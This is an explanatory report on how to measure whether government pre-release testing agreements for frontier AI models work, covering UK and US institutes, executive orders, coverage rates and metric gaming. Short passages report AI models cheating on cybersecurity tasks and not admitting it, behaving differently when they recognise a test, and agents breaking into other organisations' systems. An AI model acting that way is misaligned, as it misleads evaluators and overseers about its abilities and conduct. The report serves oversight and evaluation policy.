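# How to judge whether government agreements to test AI models before release are working

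## How governments came to test AI models before release

Under an access agreement, an AI developer lets a government body test its models, usually both before and after release. Pre-deployment testing takes place before customers or the public can use a model. The agreements cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers in the United States and the United Kingdom sign them voluntarily. Officials want to learn what a new model can do while few people outside the developer have it, and above all whether it could help someone attack computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon.

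Two bodies do most of the testing in the UK and the US. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was founded in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Five developers have announced agreements with CAISSI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

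### What a test consists of

A test begins when the developer gives the testers a way to use the model. Black-box access lets them only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. They cannot see the weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves), the training data or the code. A developer can also hand over checkpoints, saved versions of a model from particular points in its training. Testers who receive an early checkpoint can start sooner, though the model may still change before release.

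Commercial models have safeguards: training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, filters that block certain inputs and outputs, and monitoring of what users do. A tester who asks such a model for help with a cyberattack may learn only that it refuses. Developers therefore frequently give the American testers versions with reduced or removed safeguards, as NIST explained in May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

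The testers then set the model tasks. NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks the centre concentrates on. A cybersecurity task might be to find a flaw in software or break into a simulated company network. A badly worded prompt or a missing tool can make a capable model look weak, so testers also work on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. They try different prompts, connect the model to software tools and sometimes train it further.

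AI agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one, are harder to score. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The final booking may look correct even if the agent made a huge mistake along the way, and testers will find the mistake only if they review all the steps.

In the United States, evaluators from several parts of government may take part in the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. The evaluators give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that the NIST centre convenes from different agencies. After the tests, the testers also send the developer their findings and suggest ways to make the model safer. The developer decides what to change, and NIST describes the resulting changes as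 "voluntary product improvements".

### The Bletchley summit and the first memoranda

AI companies' promises to test their models came before their agreements with governments. In July and September 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden's administration, including a commitment to test the safety and security of their systems before public release. On 30 October, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI, which led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute. His administration also used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national security, to require developers to report certain information. This requirement was separate from the testing, which remained voluntary.

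On 2 November 2023, at the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, the participating governments and companies agreed on a plan to test frontier models before and after deployment. The British government announced the plan in *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. Governments would help with the testing, particularly where a model might harm national security, safety or society. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that until then only the developers had tested new models, and that "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework". The British government also launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit.

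*AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, lists the participating companies as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Ten countries and the European Union also took part. The plan was a joint statement, and each government still had to make its own arrangements with each company.

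The U.S. AI Safety Institute announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a document that sets out how two parties intend to cooperate. NIST reported in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that each memorandum provided for access to the company's major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on how to measure a model's capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. NIST's list of news includes a joint pre-deployment test by the two institutes.

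### A new name and three more companies

Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, but the institute survived. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) described the new centre as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research. Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past, saying "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." But the news site FedScoop judged in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* that the centre's primary role was more or less the same, with voluntary agreements and model evaluations still among its tasks.

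On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The agreements cover evaluations before public release, assessments afterwards and other research. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

According to the announcement, the parties had also renegotiated the older partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy programme for AI. A spokesperson told Axios that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). In June the White House called on Meta to submit its models for review too (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

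### Executive Order 14409

By then Trump had set up a second route to early access, separate from the NIST agreements and limited to models with strong hacking abilities. He was responding to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and could apparently find security flaws in much of the world's software. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners, including large technology companies and banks. The treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them. Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony because he feared that the text would make the United States lose its lead over China. WHDH's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* describes these events.

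He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Much of it concerns the defence of government computer networks. The provisions on new models are in Section 3 of the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). There Trump gave three members of his cabinet 60 days to create a classified test and a voluntary framework for developers. The three were:

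- the secretary of the treasury;
- the secretary of war, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects national security networks;
- the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks.

They had to consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. This gives NIST, whose centre holds the existing agreements with developers, an advisory role in the scheme.

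The classified test, or benchmarking process, measures how good a model is at cyber operations. The officials also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's assistant for science and technology, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War. The wording could mean that the NSA director determines only the threshold, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini reads it as giving the director the decision on each model. The firm notes that this places the review with national security officials instead of a civilian agency such as the Commerce Department. The order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities", so the officials have to do so within the classified process. They share their assessments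 with developers "as appropriate".

Under the voluntary framework a developer may do three things:

1. It may ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. It may give the government access to a covered frontier model, for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners. Requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use of the model apply to this access.
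3. It may work with the government to choose the trusted partners, which are outside organisations that receive the model early. The purpose is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking systems.

Nothing in this section of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. A developer can release a model without using the framework, and the order contains no penalty for doing so. In *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the law firm Morrison Foerster still saw practical reasons to take part, because a developer could influence the choice of trusted partners and build credibility with national security agencies. The White House stressed the scheme's narrow scope, writing on the day of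 the signing, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models."

Lawyers at Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), saw the framework as a continuation of Biden's 2023 voluntary commitments, with the emphasis moved to cybersecurity and national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes the order as continuing a federal policy that has relied largely on voluntary evaluations.

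### The framework, the Accord and another new name

A White House official told Semafor that officials had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). The companies had not yet seen its details. CBS News reported on 3 August that they would hear them at a White House meeting the next day (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests are cybersecurity assessments that developers may decline.

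Representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, came to the meeting. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会* (2026) that they met the Office of the National Cyber Director and that some were still discussing whether they needed another session to settle details. It may therefore be too strong to call the early August text "complete". Outsiders could not check, because the White House had still not published the text by 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

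On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed a different kind of commitment, a one-page voluntary document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signing came after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

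The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which the law firm Crowell & Moring describes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems. An independent external auditor is to assess whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board is to receive the reports. None of these layers is a government test, so the Accord is not an access agreement, although it covers many of the same dangers and most of the same companies.

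On the same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became CAISSI that autumn. It is still responsible for voluntary agreements with developers and leads the unclassified evaluations of national security risks, while the classified benchmark is part of the order's separate scheme. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. The centre had no permanent director at the time, and the head of NIST was filling the post.

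### Later developments, to December 2026

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that would coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. Five days later the group said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AISI before release, and had then withdrawn the request. Reuters relayed the report in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the president's representatives did not immediately respond to Reuters, so both the request and its withdrawal rest on the Telegraph's account.

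In November, the governments of Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", along with ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. The companies pledged to allow some independent testing of their models and to give early warning of dangers, as the Canadian technology site BetaKit reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

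The same month, OpenAI announced agreements with four private evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The company linked the agreements to its promise of independent assessment under the Accord. The evaluators may receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is far more than black-box access, but no government is a party to these contracts.

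In December, officials and the Accord's signatories agreed on dates for carrying it out, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by the same date. In late October, when Crowell & Moring reviewed the law, members of Congress were considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same elements.

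## What success means and what can be counted

An access agreement can do one job well and another badly, so a policymaker has to decide what it is for before choosing how to measure it. Officials and developers give four purposes for these agreements:

- informing the government about what new models can do;
- helping developers find and fix faults;
- informing the decision to release a model;
- giving the public grounds for trust.

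The testing bodies mostly describe their aims as gaining knowledge and fixing problems. The AI Security Institute wants its work on safeguards to help governments better understand AI's risks and help developers make their systems more secure. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* gives much the same aims for the American agreements, and adds that the government should understand the state of international competition in AI.

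Test results can also inform the decision to release a model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle in which developers test a model, fix it and test it again before they decide. Governments sometimes try to influence that decision too. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its next model to government-approved users, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*.

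As for trust, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, wrote that outside assessments can help confirm developers' safety claims and build confidence in them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that developers' word may not be enough because outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether the claims are accurate.

### When an agreement serves one purpose and fails another

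In June 2026, the week after Trump signed EO 14409, it emerged that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The public could no longer learn from the tests, though the government still could. CAISI was still not publishing its research in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026).

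That summer the Commerce Department also imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which led to a nineteen-day shutdown. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but its results apparently had little influence on the decision. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The agreement may have given part of the government information that didn't affect the decision about the model's availability.

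Testing helped OpenAI repair ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI used its early access to study how the system was built, but its team attacked the product after the release. The team found two security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). The fixes made the product safer, although the findings appear to have come too late to affect the release.

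Under these agreements, one government can also get information that another does not. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* reported that in September 2026 Anthropic gave early access to Mythos 5.1 to American testers but not to the UK's AISI, which had long-standing arrangements with the company.

### A chain of measures

Testing can prevent harm only through a series of steps. Testers get access, run a test and find something, the developer or the government responds, and the response prevents some harm. Input measures record what the testers receive. Output measures record what they do with it, such as the tests they run and the weaknesses they report. Outcome measures record what the testing changed. Each step has at least one measure that officials could collect:

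| Step | Candidate measure | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Days between the start of testers' access and public release | Input |
| Test | Evaluations that meet a fixed minimum of depth, listed by model and type of risk | Output |
| Finding | Serious weaknesses that testers report to the developer before release | Output |
| Response | Share of serious weaknesses that the developer fixes and testers confirm in a retest | Outcome |
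| Harm avoided | Incidents and near-misses after release, in areas that testers had examined | Outcome, by proxy |

All of these depend on definitions. The US institute's press release announcing its first agreements in 2024 didn't define an actionable finding, as *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) points out. Without a definition, one tester may report ten versions of an attack as ten findings and another may report them as one.

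Some of the data would be easy to publish. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, proposed that the government publish yearly unclassified figures on how many models it reviewed under EO 14409, how long the reviews took and how they ended. She would limit the outcomes to five: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal authority. Officials would have to give written reasons for each decision. Outsiders could then see how often reviews led to changes in a release, but not whether the changes were wise.

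### What "more than 40" evaluations can support

CAISI's total of "more than 40" evaluations by May 2026 is an output measure, and it is unclear exactly what it counts. NIST describes evaluations before release and assessments afterwards, then gives the total for "such evaluations", so the total may include both. NIST also does not say what counts as one evaluation, so testing one model for hacking, biology and chemistry could count as one or three.

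To get from this number to the claim that the agreements work, one needs four more premises:

1. Access came early enough for the results to matter.
2. The testing went deep enough.
3. The tests could have found the danger if it was there.
4. Someone acted on the results.

Checking the premise about timing would require CAISI to give three dates for each evaluation: when access began, when the developer received the findings and when the model was released. A report that arrives the day before release leaves the developer almost no time to change anything. The date access began is not enough by itself, as the ChatGPT Agent case shows.

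Evidence of an evaluation's depth would include which version of the model testers received, which tools they could use, how long they spent and which types of risk they examined. NIST gave none of these details for individual evaluations when it announced the total. Depth matters because a long project can find things that a short one misses, so forty brief evaluations might be worth less than five long ones. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that sustained work let outside teams learn the company's systems and find more complex vulnerabilities. OpenAI likewise found that continuing collaborations can be worth more than one-off tests before release.

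The premise that the tests could have found the danger is harder to check. One way would be to give testers a system with a known weakness and see whether they find it. Another would be to see whether the government's tests missed serious weaknesses that other people later discovered in a released model. The set-up also matters. OpenAI explains in its advice on third-party evaluations that an agent's performance depends partly on its harness, the software through which it uses tools and keeps track of its work. The same model may fail a task in one harness and complete it in another, so testers have to report the harness along with the score.

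Judging whether anyone acted on the results requires a record of each serious finding, the response and a retest. The public evidence is limited. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. It could document effects on policy for 40 of 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

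These figures show that the public usually cannot verify whether a company responded to a serious finding, so outsiders should not assume that a response followed each of CAISI's 40 evaluations. Companies may still have acted on some of the 86% of serious findings with no documented response, because that group would include any fault a company fixed quietly, or fixed publicly without naming who found it. The study also covers many evaluators who had no access agreement.

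OpenAI and Anthropic both described fixes that they made after government tests in 2025. More recent documents are less encouraging for CAISI. According to Transformer, OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. The companies may have left out CAISI's findings, or the findings may have been classified, so the comparison is only suggestive.

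On its own, the number is good evidence that developers kept giving CAISI models and that CAISI had the staff to test them. Both are worth knowing because CAISI is small and has no power to demand access. But the number is weak evidence that the tests made any particular model safer.

### Why harm avoided is nearly impossible to observe

Measuring the harm that testing avoided would require knowing what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. If CAISI had not tested ChatGPT Agent, criminals might have found and used the two flaws, or OpenAI's own staff or an outside researcher might have found them first.

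Finding a flaw also does not necessarily mean preventing an attack. OpenAI gave AISI information and tools that real attackers would not have, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This made testing faster, but it also let AISI find some failures that malicious users would have had much more trouble finding. OpenAI ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards too, so it is hard to say which improvements were due to the government.

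The worst harms are also rare. If no one carries out a biological attack with the help of an AI model next year, the tests may have worked, or no one may have tried. Comparing tested models with untested ones would not show which is true, because the two groups come from different developers and have different abilities and users.

An AI model can cause harm without being released. In April 2026 unauthorised users gained access to Mythos, which was not on general release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, cited this case when it called checks before release "necessary but insufficient" and asked for a system for reporting incidents and near-misses.

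Near-misses are easier to count than harms that never happened, and there are more of them than disasters. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the definitions of "control incident" and "near-miss" that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that no one instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

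Counting near-misses has two problems as a proxy for harm avoided. First, if an attacker hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the definition would probably exclude attacks like the one CAISI developed against ChatGPT Agent. Second, a rise in near-misses could mean that models have become more dangerous, or only that companies have become better at noticing and reporting problems.

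One can instead measure how hard it is to defeat a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets around those safeguards on many kinds of request. In December 2025 AISI reported that the time its testers needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that every system AISI tested was still vulnerable. This measure is closer to an outcome than a count of tests is. The testers presumably gained experience over the same period, which makes the increase more impressive. But the developers were also improving their safeguards for other reasons, so AISI cannot take credit for the whole increase.

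### What a clean result means

When testers find nothing dangerous, the model may be safe, or the testers may have had too little time, used poor prompts or tested a version whose safeguards hid what it could do. The model may also have recognised the test and behaved differently. The result looks the same in each case, so a policymaker can't interpret it without knowing how the testers worked.

High scores can mislead as well. AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not admit it when asked. If a model reaches the answer by a shortcut, its score may overstate its hacking skill, and the shortcut may also show that the model breaks rules to finish a task.

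Evaluators are cautious about how well test results predict behaviour in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. Tests of an agent have more sources of variation than tests of a model that only answers questions, and tests of several agents together have still more.

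Models' awareness of tests adds to the difficulty. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe no one is watching or controlling them. The problem affects tests of how a model chooses to behave more than tests of what it can do, though a model could in principle hide an ability too.

None of these evaluators concluded that testing is useless. Conrad Stosz, who leads governance at the AI research nonprofit Transluce, said it is hard to know at any moment whether evaluations are sufficient, but he counted their results among the industry's best evidence on safety. Mallen thought there was now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. A test can support a limited conclusion like this even when it cannot predict everything a model will do after release.

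### What happens when a measure becomes a target

If officials judge a testing centre by one published number, the staff have a reason to raise that number. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. To report more evaluations, a centre can run many shallow tests, split one project into several or test models already on sale, which is easier than arranging early access. None of this requires dishonesty. A manager with a small staff and a yearly target might choose three quick tests over one difficult one.

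The other measures have their own weak points:

- A developer can lengthen the access period by handing over an early checkpoint that differs a great deal from the final model.
- Testers can raise the number of findings by reporting minor faults separately.
- Both sides can improve the share of serious faults that the developer fixes by calling the difficult ones minor.
- A company can reduce its count of near-misses by looking for fewer of them.

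Test scores can also be gamed. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests with CAISI, said that models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests, doing well on those questions without gaining the broader ability. He argued in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that governments need tests that models have never seen. The partners' first such test, DualChem, has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for both harmless and harmful purposes, and Scale has kept its data private.

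*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, expresses doubt that evaluation results will much affect companies' safeguards or their decisions to train and deploy models. Even with so many problems in measurement, officials could check this by asking developers to record their release plans before the results arrive and again afterwards.

Imperfect measures can also expose failure even when they cannot prove success. If testers' access began after release, no pre-deployment testing took place under the agreement, no matter how many tests were counted that year. If a serious fault has no recorded response months later, someone should explain why. A government that received no access to a model, as happened to AISI with Mythos 5.1, cannot have learned about it from its own tests.

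Measures are hardest to game when no single party controls them. One example is the number of serious weaknesses that outsiders discover after release in areas government testers had examined, since neither the developer nor the testers decide who finds them. But such discoveries may take months and depend on how many people are looking. The share of serious faults that testers confirm as fixed is also fairly hard to game if the developer and testers agree on what counts as serious before the test begins, because the developer then has to make a change that withstands another attack.

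Someone still has to check the published totals against the underlying dates, findings and retests. Auditors with security clearance could do this while keeping the technical details secret. Before Trump signed EO 14409, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked him to give the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, authority to audit the reviews. Hickok (2026) noted in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order gives that office no role and does not require unclassified summaries for Congress.

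## Which models, developers and governments are included

Coverage is the share of relevant models that a government body tested under an agreement before a named event, usually public release:

coverage = relevant models tested before the event ÷ all relevant models

The share of models tested depends heavily on which models are counted. Suppose developers release 20 models in a year, 10 of them major. A government institute tests 12 of the 20 before release, including 9 of the major ones. The developers also have 5 powerful models that they use only internally, and the institute tests none of these.

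| Relevant models | Tested | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All releases | 12 | 20 | 60% |
| Major releases | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Major releases and internal models | 9 | 15 | 60% |

The institute did the same work in every row, but a minister and a critic could truthfully report it as 90% and 60% by choosing different denominators. Officials should therefore fix the denominator before they start counting. They should also name the models that testers missed, because 90% is a poor result if the one untested major release was the most capable of the ten at hacking.

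### Choosing the denominator

If coverage is measured across all releases, a small, cheap model counts as much as a flagship. Testers with few staff may sensibly skip the small one, so low coverage isn't necessarily a failure.

Major releases are a better denominator, but someone has to define "major". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute can test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. This is a reasonable priority for a testing body but a weak denominator, because nobody can be sure that a model is a jump until someone has tested it. An institute that draws up the list afterwards can also leave out models it never received. A cruder rule set in advance, such as counting every model that a developer presents as its most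 capable, would be harder to manipulate.

It can also be unclear whether to count two versions of a model separately. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved cybersecurity and life-sciences organisations. TechSpot reported that both are versions of one underlying model and that Mythos has fewer restrictions. They could count as one model when testing capabilities, but they are two when testing safeguards, because their safeguards differ.

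The event used to define release also affects which models are counted. Mythos 5.1 went only to approved partners, so a count of models tested before public release would omit it, while a count based on first use by anyone outside the developer and the government would include it.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download and run them. Governments need no agreement to test such a model once it is released, but by then nobody can recall it. Leaving these models out of the total when measuring testing coverage would hide a growing part of the risk. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Testing a closed model therefore gives some warning of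 what people may be able to download half a year later, even if no open-weight developer signs an agreement.

Models used only inside a company are the hardest to count, because outsiders may not know they exist. The framework under EO 14409 offers little help, because the government's period of access depends on a planned release to trusted partners, which purely internal models don't have. To measure coverage of these models, officials would need a confidential list from each developer and a different event to measure from, such as the day staff first use the model for ordinary work.

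Five companies have announced agreements with the American centre, but the models covered also need to be counted, because an agreement with a company does not guarantee access to everything it makes. AISI, for example, did not receive Mythos 5.1 despite its long-standing arrangements with Anthropic.

### What the British government discloses

The number of models tested can be as hard to find as the total. In January 2026 a member of the UK Parliament noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it can test, citing commercial and security sensitivities. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange.

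Ministers have said more about successes. In June one told the House of Lords that AISI was among a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A month earlier a minister had described AISI as one of the only labs in the world that "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed models, according to another Westminster Brief transcript. "Engaged" could mean anything from a phone call to a full test. The claim is also about companies rather than models, so it would be true even if each company had shared one model and withheld several others.

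If a government announces only the models it received, its published record will make coverage look better than it was. A yearly total would correct this without naming any model. For instance, AISI could report that it had tested seven of the nine models that met its definition of major.

### Were the 2023 commitments kept?

When the testing agreement was announced at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, nobody defined what it covered. Rishi Sunak said publicly that governments and companies would test new models together before release, but neither he nor the British government's announcement specified which models the companies would share, with which government, or how long before release. Even the number of companies is unclear, because the list of companies names Google and Google DeepMind separately.

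In April 2024 Politico reported that few developers had given the British institute early access. Whether they had broken a promise depends on how one reads the plan. Most were failing if each had promised to give the institute every important new model before release, but a single joint project could have been enough if they had promised only to collaborate on testing in some form. The companies' public comments did not dispute that there had been an agreement, so it is hard to believe that they had promised nothing. But no published text sets out specific duties, so no one can point to a clause that a company broke. The fairest verdict is probably that most of the companies were slow to do what Sunak had told the public they would do.

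Access improved later, as the tests of Gemini 3, Mythos and Fable show, but it did not extend to every company at the summit. Amazon Web Services, Inflection AI, Meta and Mistral AI were on the Bletchley list but are not among the five companies that have announced agreements with the American centre. One of those five, xAI, was not on the list.

### The secret threshold

Under EO 14409, the relevant models are the covered frontier models, but the threshold that defines them is classified. The main argument for secrecy, given by Hickok, is that a public test could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. Publishing the test could also help developers train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on it.

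People outside government cannot get the criteria or results through freedom of information requests, so they cannot tell whether officials apply the threshold consistently. Developers may not know much more. Wilson Sonsini points out that the order sets no deadline for the government to answer a developer who asks about a model. Developers also have limited ability to challenge a decision, because the standard is undefined and the record is classified. Hickok expects participating companies to learn their own models' scores, but she notes that staff without security clearance may not.

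By 13 October the administration had still not published the framework built around the test. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that in August the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed two unknowns about its scope: which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

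It is also uncertain how voluntary the scheme is. CNBC reported in July that the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Coverage of the most capable American models may be close to complete if developers need approval in practice, but may not be if they can decline.

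The public can therefore learn almost nothing from a coverage rate for covered frontier models. Officials could report 100% without saying how many models that was. The rate could also be high because, if officials mostly classify models that developers bring to them, models from developers who stay away would not be counted in the total. Because the test for whether a model is covered concerns hacking, a model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking would also be left out.

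In October Mingyan Liu proposed a partial remedy in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch errors. She wants the Department of Defense to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term technical work for the government. They already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already hold defence contracts.

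The assessors would be independent of developers under the proposal, but less clearly independent of the NSA, which belongs to the department that would appoint them. The public also would not learn where the threshold lies. The main benefit would be a second opinion, because the assessors could classify a sample of models themselves. The government could then publish how often they disagreed with the NSA without revealing the test.

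### The dispute over Britain's access

AISI had been testing Anthropic's models for some time before September 2026. In April it published an evaluation of an early version of Mythos, the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the original Mythos. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute. That claim seems to conflict with the reports from 2024. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* claimed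 more narrowly that AISI had not previously been left out of early tests of Anthropic's models.

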